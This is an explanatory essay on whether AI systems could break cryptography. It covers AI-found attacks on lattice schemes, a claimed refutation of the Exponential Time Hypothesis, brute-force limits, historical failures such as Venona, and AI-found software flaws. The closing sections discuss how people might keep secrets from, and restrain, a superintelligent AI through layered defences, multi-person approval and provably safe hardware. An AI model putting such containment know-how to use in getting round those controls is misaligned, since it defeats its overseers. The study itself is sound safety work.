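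News of the paper leaked through a small piece of cryptanalysis. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known the title without revealing it in the meantime. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. A good hash function is hard to invert when the input is random, but the title of a technical paper is far from random. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.

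### Why this doesn't break ML-KEM

All three versions of ML-KEM use blocks of *n* = 256 coefficients, and the more secure versions have more blocks, which means a larger *k*. So the algorithm's main advantage, that its running time grows slowly with *n*, doesn't apply. Its running time grows quickly with *k*, because *p*(*k*) is in the exponent. If *p*(*k*) were *k*², for example, going from two blocks to four would turn an attack of 2^1,000 steps into one of 2^4,000.

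The formula also leaves out important constants. CIRG estimates that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, this attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. With *n* at 256 and everything else in the exponent set to 1, the formula gives only 2^64 steps, so the rank and the hidden constants must multiply the exponent by more than 15.

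This figure counts operations, and it should be compared with other operation counts. It doesn't measure how large the machine has to be, because the same qubits can carry out many operations one after another. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or roughly 2^33. ML-KEM's designers estimated that the best ordinary attack on its smallest version takes about 2^151 basic operations. Even an attacker with a quantum computer would therefore do far better with the ordinary attack than with the new algorithm. CIRG used AI models to optimize the new attack and estimate its operation count, so the figure is rough, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than 2^800 for the attack to be competitive.

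The algorithm is better suited to attacking FN-DSA, the lattice signature scheme that NIST is still preparing, because the scheme's larger version doubles *n* from 512 to 1,024. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains nothing until *n* is far larger than 1,024. He advises people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change than by waiting.

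The result matters more to the case for trusting structured lattices. Until now, ML-KEM's defenders could argue that attackers gained little from the structure. If the new algorithm is correct, the structure helps a quantum attacker once the blocks are large enough. That would also weaken the worst-case proofs for structured lattices.

No one knows whether the algorithm can be turned into a practical attack. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they would make real systems easier to break. Aaronson, in the post that Tsai quotes, says a lot may depend on whether the computation required can be made to grow more slowly with the rank. Reuters reported that Anthropic had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards, while the BBC reported that the company said the method could not be extended into a practical threat (both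 reports appear in Tsai's collection). These statements are compatible if Anthropic expects any practical attack to come from a different method.

Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on lattices without extra structure, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Other papers in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for schemes such as FrodoKEM, whose public keys are about 13 times as large as ML-KEM's.

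A failed search for an attack is stronger evidence of security when more effort went into it. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which cryptosystems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. It also urged NIST to standardize public-key schemes based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

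On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on the hardest formulas. An algorithm could then reduce the exponent by some fraction, but that fraction couldn't approach 1 as formulas get larger.

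Both companies claim algorithms that take

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O hides a constant. Since √log *n* eventually outgrows log log *n*, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*. The algorithms also count all the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a formula of two clauses, (*a* OR *b*) and (*b* OR *c*). Five of the eight ways to assign true and false satisfy both. The clauses share *b*, so one can't count solutions for each clause separately and multiply. The method gets around this in four steps:

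1. Write each clause as an arithmetic expression that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiply the expressions and add up the results for all eight assignments. The total is the number of solutions.
2. In the second clause only, replace *b* with (1 − *T*)*b* + *Tc*, where *T* is a number that one can adjust. The total is now 5 − 2*T*.
3. Set *T* to 1. The second clause now reads (*c* OR *c*), so the clauses no longer share a variable. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
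4. Work out the slope of the line at *T* = 1, which is −2, and follow the line back to *T* = 0. This gives 5, the number of solutions to the original formula.

Shamir's secret sharing uses the same fact, that values of a polynomial at other points determine its value at 0. For a large formula, the algorithm chooses values of *T* at which the variables almost separate into many small groups. Counting within a small group takes little computation. Finding the slopes takes more, because the groups separate only at the chosen values of *T* and are linked again at any value nearby. Most of the proof is about limiting the computation needed for the groups, their remaining links and the slopes at the same time.

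### How far have others checked it?

OpenAI's model produced its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but is still enough to refute the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Anthropic published a Lean proof too.

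Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organizing the independent review. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned that their participation should not count as certification. Dias and Lima take OpenAI's proofs at face value without judging whether they are correct, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false.

The refutation is probably correct. A computer has checked every step of the formal proof, and two companies claim the same bound. The reviewers still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, including how it counts an algorithm's steps.

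If the refutation is correct, ETH lasted 27 years, longer than any of the broken schemes listed in the previous section. But experts had never trusted ETH the way they trust AES. Williams had publicly doubted it for years, and he told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred the refutation to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

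### Why it doesn't give P = NP or break a cipher

P = NP only if some algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the claimed algorithms are far slower than that. The table compares the number of steps for a formula with a million variables, with all hidden constants set to 1.

| Steps for *n* variables | Steps for a million variables | What such an algorithm would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^*n* | 2^1,000,000 | Nothing new, since this is trying every assignment |
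| 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) | About 2^706,000 | ETH is false |
| 2^(*n*^0.9) | About 2^251,000 | The older Satisfiability Hypothesis is false too |
| 2^((log₂ *n*)²) | About 2^397 | Every NP problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| *n*³ | About 2^60 | P = NP |

In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which says that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to the input's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.9. Brunner and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the same statement about the number of variables in 3-SAT. The new algorithms don't contradict the hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues suggest using it in place of ETH. Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems are hard, and NDTV reports that one researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, feared for about 50 of his own. Brunner and colleagues find that many of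 these results still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implies that 3-SAT needs about 2^(√*n*) steps on formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the power of *n* in that exponent from 0.5 to 0.49.

The new technique also has limits. Dias and Lima prove that the four-step version above takes at least about 2^(√*n*) steps on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, so no refinement of it could reach polynomial time. Their proof assumes a particular way of counting steps and doesn't cover OpenAI's two sharper versions.

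The algorithms don't help with any formula that could exist in practice either. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the hidden constant. If it were 3, the general method would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's best proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees no saving until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the basic bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every assignment only when the number of clauses has more than 2,000 digits. Both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

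Even with small constants, such an algorithm would be a poor way to attack AES. An attacker would have to write the key search as a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable for each gate in a circuit that computes AES, which comes to tens of thousands of variables. With 30,000 variables, a hidden constant of 1 and the better of OpenAI's two bounds, the algorithm would take about 2^9,300 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every 128-bit key.

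Cryptography can also survive attacks that save many more steps than this. The number field sieve cuts the work of factoring a 2,048-bit number from more than 2^1,000 steps to about 2^117, and that exponent grows roughly with the cube root of the key length. RSA users responded by choosing longer keys. Researchers have already used OpenAI's algorithm to build attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices, according to CIRG, but these too take only slightly less than exponential time.

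## Could a sufficiently intelligent attacker break any cipher?

With HAWK, an AI system found a weakness that two rounds of expert review had missed. It is tempting to generalize from such cases:

1. People with limited minds design every defence.
2. A greater mind can find flaws that the designers missed.
3. So a great enough mind can break any defence.

In October 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asked whether elliptic curves and lattices have weaknesses "that we are simply not smart enough to discover but bots soon will be", according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*. Around 2016, in an online debate between the pseudonymous writers lazygraduatestudent and gwern, another commenter made the broader claim that a superintelligent AI could be "practically omnipotent, from a human point of view".

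A sufficiently intelligent attacker could break any cipher only if every cipher had a flaw. People of limited intelligence sometimes build defences without flaws, and for a few ciphers they can prove that there are none.

### Ciphers with no flaw to find

Frank Miller, a California banker, published the first one-time pad. An attacker more intelligent than Miller still can't break it, because the secrecy proof covers every procedure that takes in a ciphertext and produces an answer, and any attacker has to use such a procedure. The conclusion that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could break any cipher is therefore false for unconditionally secure ciphers.

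A more intelligent eavesdropper may guess the message better from other information, but intercepting the ciphertext won't improve the guess.

### Trying every key

Ciphers with short keys have no such proof, and an attacker can always try every key. The table shows what this takes.

| | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Number of keys | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| Time at 10^18 keys a second | About 10^13 years | About 4 × 10^51 years |
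| Minimum energy at room temperature, erasing one bit per key | About 10^18 joules | About 3 × 10^56 joules |
| Steps for a quantum search | About 2^64 | About 2^128 |

The fastest supercomputers do roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and testing one AES key takes many operations. Even at 10^18 keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

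The energy figures come from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An ordinary computer overwrites at least one bit for each key it tests, so it needs at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules to try every 256-bit key. The Sun, which has about five billion years left, emits about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year and would take about 3 × 10^22 years to emit that much energy.

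Cooling the computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to the temperature of deep space, would make the minimum energy a hundred times lower, but that is still the lifetime output of about 27 billion stars like the Sun. Testing an AES key on an ordinary computer also erases thousands of bits rather than one, which raises the total in proportion.

For 128-bit keys, the minimum energy is only about three days of the world's electricity. Real computers use vastly more, but Landauer's limit itself gives AES-128 little protection. Its protection comes from the number of machines an attacker would need. A trillion computers that each tested 10^18 keys a second could finish in 11 years. Nobody on Earth could build them, but an attacker who could use a large part of the Sun's output might. Against such an attacker, only the 256-bit key is safe from this kind of search.

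Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and then running backwards to clear them. In principle, a slow enough machine of this kind could test keys using almost no energy, so the energy figures don't prove that trying 2^256 keys is impossible. Even so, if each of the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth were a computer that tested a billion keys a second, the search would take about 37 billion years.

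A quantum computer running Grover's search needs far fewer steps than an ordinary search. Grover's search gives every key an *amplitude*, and the square of a key's amplitude is the probability that the attacker gets that key when measuring the result. With 256-bit keys, the right key starts with an amplitude of 1/2^128. Each step adds roughly twice that, so the amplitude gets close to 1 after about 2^128 steps. An ordinary search adds only 1/2^256 to the probability of success with each key it tries.

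But, as with AES-128, the steps have to run in sequence, and extra machines speed up the search only by the square root of their number. For a 256-bit key, a quantum computer that evaluated AES a billion times a second would need about 10^22 years, and finishing in a year would take about 10^44 such machines. In 1997, Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that no quantum algorithm that only tests keys can do substantially better than Grover's method, however clever the attacker is.

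### A shortcut has to exist before anyone can find it

To break AES-256, then, an attacker needs a shortcut that uses the cipher's inner workings. Either some program of less than a gigabyte recovers AES-256 keys within 2^80 steps, or none does. (Without a limit on size, the program could contain a table of all the answers.) A more intelligent attacker is more likely to find such a program if one exists, but if none exists, no attacker can find one, just as no one can find a fraction whose square is exactly 2.

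*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, makes this point about hard questions in general. It adds that even a superintelligence often couldn't tell in advance whether a shortcut exists. Because it is so hard to prove that there is no shortcut, the essay argues, the fact that nobody knows of one usually doesn't settle the question.

Even if a shortcut existed, an attacker might not be able to find it. There are 2^8,000,000,000 possible one-gigabyte programs, far too many to test. The attacker would have to work out the right one by reasoning, which may also be infeasible.

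Outperforming people also helps less in breaking a cipher than in competing against them. In the 2016 debate, lazygraduatestudent, who studied complexity theory, pointed out that an AI doesn't need to solve Go, only to play it better than its human opponents. It can win by exploiting their mistakes, which it can't do against a cipher. An AI might improve the best attack on AES by a factor of a million, far more than any person could, and still be unable to read a single message.

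Whether a shortcut exists for *every* short-key cipher depends on which of Impagliazzo's five worlds we live in.

| World | What a sufficiently intelligent attacker could break | What an equally intelligent designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland | Every short-key cipher and every signature scheme | Use longer keys if the attacks are slow enough, and otherwise rely on unconditional schemes |
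| Minicrypt | Every public-key encryption scheme, and any secret-key cipher that happens to be weak | Find a secret-key cipher that no feasible attacker can break |
| Cryptomania | Any scheme that happens to be weak | Find a public-key scheme that no feasible attacker can break |

Here, "break" means break in polynomial time, which could still be too slow in practice. In the first three worlds, a sufficiently intelligent attacker could break any short-key cipher. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, some ciphers withstand every feasible attacker, however intelligent, but they may not be the ciphers we use. Even in Cryptomania, AES, RSA and ML-KEM could all have fatal flaws.

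Some writers nevertheless treat complexity theory as a firm limit on any intelligence. The venture capital firm Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that hard problems could form boxes "that no intelligence can escape". The essay concedes that P ≠ NP is unproven but treats this as a tiny gap. The gap is larger, because short-key ciphers could all fail even if P ≠ NP. One of the essay's examples of a hard problem is knapsack, but Shamir broke the knapsack-based Merkle–Hellman cipher without solving the general knapsack problem. In the 2016 debate, lazygraduatestudent argued more carefully that people could keep messages secret from a superintelligence *if* some plausible assumptions hold. Even gwern, who disputed much of the rest, agreed that an AI couldn't find an AES key by brute force.

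### Why failed attacks say less about a stronger attacker

The evidence for these assumptions is that many people have looked for attacks and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find an attack if one existed.

Suppose 1,000 schemes look equally sound, but 200 of them have a practical attack. Over 20 years, human researchers find 160 of the attacks. Users abandon those schemes and keep the other 840, of which 40 can still be broken. The chance that any one scheme in use can be broken has fallen from 20% to about 5%. The remaining attacks are the hardest for people to find, so further human research might turn up only a few each decade.

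An AI that could find 95% of the attacks that people missed would break 38 of the 840 schemes, perhaps within weeks. The 20 years of failed attacks are still good evidence that a scheme has no flaw, but they can't show that an attacker who is better at finding flaws would miss the ones people missed.

The AI's failure to break a scheme is also stronger evidence that the scheme is secure. In this invented example, only two of the 802 remaining schemes can still be broken, so the risk falls to about 0.25%. This is why the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan welcomed Anthropic's work on lattices. He told NPR that attempts by the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). But nobody knows what share of the missed attacks today's models would find, and their failure to break a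 scheme is weak evidence that a much more capable successor would fail too.

### Why secret-key ciphers look safer than public-key ones

The cryptographer JP Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, told a friend he wasn't worried that Mythos could break it. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he predicts that language models won't break any established scheme. He also thinks Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it did find.

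Aumasson's main reason is that secret-key ciphers and hash functions have no mathematical structure to exploit. The hash function BLAKE3 is a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations. XOR treats each bit separately, but addition carries from one bit to the next. For example, 0111 ⊕ 0001 is 0110, while 0111 + 0001 is 1000. Simple equations for one operation become complicated when they also have to describe the other, and BLAKE3 alternates between the two many times. Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares designing such a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence would help to dig it out.

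Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on these ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which looks for predictable effects of changing the input. Researchers have explored this area so thoroughly that he thinks an AI is unlikely to discover a new class of attack. This argument is weaker than his argument about structure, because researchers have missed a whole class of attack before. IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974, while working on DES, the US standard cipher before AES. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990, about 16 years later.

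Public-key schemes are more exposed, because the problems behind them need much more structure. Mathematicians have found only a handful of suitable problems, and few people have spent years trying to break any of them, so an AI that adds the equivalent of thousands of skilled analysts has more left to discover. Structure can help attackers, though it doesn't have to. Aumasson's example is VSH, a hash function built from RSA-like operations. Its structure allowed a proof that collisions are hard to find, but attackers could still find inputs for a given hash.

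### Forecasts about elliptic curves and lattices

Buterin's warning in October was about public-key schemes. He said there was a good chance that the security of lattices at practical sizes "will take serious hits from the next two years of AI math", as The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reports. He compared lattices with RSA, whose keys and signatures have to be nearly 400 bytes long instead of 64 because of faster factoring methods. *Pollard's rho*, a fairly simple method, finds a prime factor *p* in about √*p* steps, so it would take about 2^128 steps to factor a 64-byte number. The number field sieve takes only about 2^64, and researchers used it to factor a 64-byte number in 1999. Buterin argued that if AI fits 50 years of mathematics into two, it could plausibly weaken lattices in a similar way.

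If it did, the best attack on ML-KEM's smallest version might need only 2^75 operations instead of about 2^151, and a well-funded attacker could manage that. Users could restore security by switching to larger keys, as they did with RSA, but messages sent with the old keys would be exposed. Buterin recommends larger lattice keys and, where they suffice, hash-based schemes. He also advises cryptocurrency holders not to rush, saying he has lost more money to botched migrations than to hacks.

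Eight weeks later, Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for structured lattices. Buterin called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The findings support the direction of his forecast, since AI found new mathematics that exploits the structure of lattices, but they don't yet confirm the forecast because the algorithm is slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use.

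Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, went further than Buterin and warned in October that a mathematical breakthrough could let ordinary computers break elliptic-curve signatures, in the worst case within months. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase and co-author of the Katz and Lindell textbook, replied that there is "no evidence whatsoever" that the assumptions behind elliptic curves have weakened, according to The Block's *Crypto industry split over Justin Drake's AI warning* (2026). Lindell was right about the published evidence, and without such evidence Drake had little basis for a date. But the lack of evidence doesn't rule out such a breakthrough, which could come without any warning, as with SIKE.

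In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had unpublished results that would break some cryptography in use. He had also repeated a rumour about a fast factoring method, but added that the results he was nearly certain of were far from that. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) includes these caveats, which many social media posts left out. On 27 November he predicted a theoretical advance that wouldn't endanger deployed systems, and Anthropic published one three days later.

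A US official said the NSA's warning of 2 December concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Neither the agency nor the companies have said what it is. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet. The agency would hardly advise this if it knew of a fast way to factor numbers of that size. It also left its recommendations on lattice schemes unchanged. The discovery could still be serious for some other system, but outsiders can't judge that until someone publishes it.

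### The same intelligence can work for the defence

The argument from superior intelligence compares a brilliant attacker with an ordinary designer. But designers can use the same AI systems. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, said that if Anthropic's results hold up, AI should help to design future standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. AI can also check the human work that security depends on. Aumasson asked language models to look for errors in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them. (A faulty proof doesn't mean that the scheme is insecure.)

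If one-way functions exist, the designer of a secret-key cipher has a large advantage over the attacker. Doubling AES-128 from 10 rounds to 20 would make it about half as fast, but the attacker's work would probably much more than double, since attacks usually get much harder with each added round.

An AI might even prove that a cipher is secure. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP contains the families of polynomials computable with few additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes sums with exponentially many terms. A proof that the two differ is a lower bound, a kind of theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so AI can help to prove that problems are hard as well as find ways to solve them.

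But VP ≠ VNP isn't known to imply P ≠ NP, let alone that one-way functions exist. A proof that AES-256 is secure would also have to cover 256-bit keys specifically, for instance by showing that no circuit with fewer than 2^100 gates can find them. The best proven lower bounds for explicit functions in NP are still only about four gates per input bit. And if AES-256 does have a shortcut, no designer, however intelligent, can prove that it doesn't.

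Designers also have to choose a cipher before they know which attacks it will face, and a stronger one designed later can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. An attacker can keep a discovery secret, as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis, so designers may not know that they need a new cipher.

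## Does an unbreakable cipher make an unbreakable defence?

Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their telegrams in the 1940s with one-time pads, yet American codebreakers read parts of more than 2,900 of them. Shannon's proof is correct, but it assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. The Soviets had used some keys twice. Every security proof likewise covers only a model of what the attacker can see and do, and real attackers can exploit anything the model leaves out.

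### Two messages under one key

If a sender encrypts two messages, *m*₁ and *m*₂, with the same key *k*, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The key cancels because *k* ⊕ *k* is all zeros, so the result depends only on the messages.

With a pad that shifts letters, the eavesdropper subtracts instead. In the earlier example, the key FUIAT turned HELLO into MYTLH. If the sender uses FUIAT again to encrypt LATER, the ciphertext is QUBEK. The eavesdropper counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, subtracts the second ciphertext from the first, and adds 26 to any negative result. This gives 22, 4, 18, 7 and 23, which are also the differences between HELLO and LATER, so any guess at the first message determines the second.

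| Guess for the first message | Second message that would follow |
|---|---|
| MONEY | QKVXB |
| LATER | PWBXU |
| HELLO | LATER |

All three guesses fit MYTLH equally well, but only HELLO also makes the second ciphertext decrypt to a readable message. Two letters of English together carry at most about 3 bits, while each difference supplies 4.7 bits, so in a long enough text usually only one pair of messages fits.

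### How the Soviet pads came to be duplicated

A Soviet code clerk used a codebook to replace words and phrases with four-digit numbers, then added digits from the pad. According to an account by Cecil Phillips, one of the American codebreakers, in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), the KGB's cryptographic centre printed more than 35,000 pages of key twice in early 1942. Each page held 300 digits, so the centre duplicated over 10 million digits of key. It bound the copies into different pads, often with different page numbers.

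Phillips wrote that the reason for the duplication was unknown. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an NSA history, attributes it to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow and says the duplicates went to users far apart. A clerk could therefore use each page only once, as the rules required, and still share a key with someone in another office.

Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first evidence of duplicate pad pages in 1943, in telegrams about trade. The KGB made the search easier in May 1944, when it changed the way it marked each telegram's starting place in the pad. Each telegram now carried an unencrypted group of digits from the pad, so two telegrams with the same group in the right position had been encrypted with the same page. Benson and Warner suggest that the change was cosmetic and meant to please superiors, who may have heard that the Americans were about to break a Soviet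 code.

Finding a duplicated page did not guarantee that anyone could read the messages (Hatch, 2022, *Venona*). In the HELLO example, a wrong guess produces obvious gibberish, but here it produced another set of code numbers, and the analysts didn't have the codebook. They had to invent new techniques to remove the key, and the linguist Meredith Gardner then worked out what the numbers meant.

NSA's *Venona Story* reports that codebreakers could read 1.8% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944. The 1942 telegrams used very few duplicated pages. The translators marked some gaps "unrecovered", meaning that more text might have solved them, and others "unrecoverable", because the clerk had used a page with no duplicate. The project continued until 1980, but analysis could not fill the unrecoverable gaps.

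### Random keys that were easy to predict

In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some code from OpenSSL, the library that generates many of its keys. A checking tool had flagged the code, but that code fed unpredictable data into the random-number generator. Without it, the generator's only varying input was the program's process number, which had at most 32,768 values.

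For a given type of computer and key size, the generator could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys. An attacker could generate them all, then look up a victim's public key to find the matching private key. A 2,048-bit RSA key made this way offered about 15 bits of security instead of 112, although factoring was no easier than before. The keys looked random and the encryption worked normally, and nobody reported the problem publicly until May 2008.

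A one-time pad from this generator would have been just as weak. With only 15 bits of uncertainty in the key, about five letters of English would normally be enough to identify the right pad.

### Side channels and programming errors

A *side channel* is information that a device gives away while it computes, such as how long it takes, how much power it uses or what radio signals it emits. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that measuring how long computations take can reveal private keys, including RSA keys.

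Even an unconditionally secure authentication tag can fail when the real system differs from the model in the proof. Suppose a receiver checks a 16-byte tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. The check takes slightly longer each time another byte is right, so a forger can find the tag byte by byte, trying up to 256 values for each. That takes at most 4,096 guesses, each repeated to average out random delays, instead of about 2^128. The proof assumes that a rejected forger learns only that the tag was wrong. Programmers can restore that condition by making the program always compare all 16 bytes. Attacks that blind the detectors in quantum key distribution exploit the same kind of mismatch.

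Code can also be wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found errors in the world's most popular cryptographic libraries, in code for the AES-GCM encryption mode and for TLS and SSH, which protect web traffic and remote logins. Some of the errors let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Anthropic considered three of them important enough to promise reports on, and two of those three had no patch yet.

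Many of these errors are hard to find with ordinary automated testing. A common method feeds a program random input and waits for it to crash, but a program that accepts a forged certificate doesn't crash. To notice the error, the tester has to know what the program was supposed to do. Anthropic says Mythos can reliably distinguish what a program is supposed to do from what it actually does.

### Stolen keys and messages in plain view

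An attacker who controls a computer doesn't need to break its encryption, because they can read messages before the computer encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers, and it wrote a working attack. It did both without human help after the initial request. The attack added the attacker's own key to the list of keys allowed to log in, so the server's cryptography worked correctly and let the attacker log in.

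In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that AI was changing cybersecurity but not advancing cryptography. Adding one bit to a key barely affects the user but doubles the work of trying every key. Computer security gives defenders no such advantage, and a single new flaw can change which side is ahead overnight. Schneier argues that mathematics "can't actually secure anything" until people put it into software, run it on hardware and configure it. He says AI systems already find and exploit software flaws better than people and will probably learn to write patches too, so he doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will win.

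Anthropic published its attack on HAWK eight weeks later, which made Schneier's claim about cryptography look too strong. His comparison still holds for the published results, because HAWK was not in use, while the errors in the libraries and in FreeBSD affected software that people were already running.

People can leak secrets too. William Weisband, a KGB agent, worked at the codebreakers' headquarters from 1945 to 1950. The British intelligence officer Kim Philby, also a Soviet agent, regularly received summaries of the decrypted telegrams as part of his job. The Soviets learned about the secret codebreaking without breaking any American cipher, although they could not take back telegrams they had already sent.

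Michael Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, consider how two people could keep messages from a superintelligent AI. The authors, who wrote a report on the question for the research organization RAND, give the AI more abilities step by step, and the defenders respond to each:

- The AI finds stored keys, so the defenders move their keys offline.
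- It might pick up stray signals, so they shield their equipment.
- It might break current public-key schemes, so they switch to post-quantum ones.
- It might even discover new physics, so they use a one-time pad made from truly random bits.

They argue that each layer takes the attacker time and energy to get past and makes detection more likely, but they don't claim that the layers give perfect protection. They also doubt that an AI could rely on persuading people to help it, and suggest requiring several people to approve an action or splitting a secret among them.

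The one-time pad protects messages only in transit, however, and it makes key storage harder. Instead of a 32-byte key, the defenders have to guard a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Requiring several people to approve an action wouldn't have stopped Philby either, because his job gave him the summaries in readable form.

### Can a proof cover the whole system?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proofs from ciphers to software, hardware and even institutions, so that they would restrain a superintelligent AI. It argues that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible or prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. For example, one program that checks proofs covering all of mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long.

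This makes it possible to use work from an AI that nobody trusts:

1. People write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do.
2. The AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A simple checker, which the AI had no part in writing, verifies the proof.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program whose proof fails.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put such checks in computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA. The hardware would also need sensors to detect tampering, so that it could erase its keys. They want a proof that these sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

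Programmers have proved some substantial software correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 9,000 lines of code came with about 200,000 lines of proof. But the proof assumes the processor works as specified and doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. His team used software to convert what the network had learned into an ordinary program, then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Since then, AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of research-level theorems, so the forecast that they would soon be good at finding proofs has held up well.

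Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, because a computer has only finitely many states. That is true in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to write. Checking every state of a machine with just 1,000 bits of memory could take 2^1000 steps. So a system can be safe even though nobody will ever prove that it is, and AES-256 may be an example.

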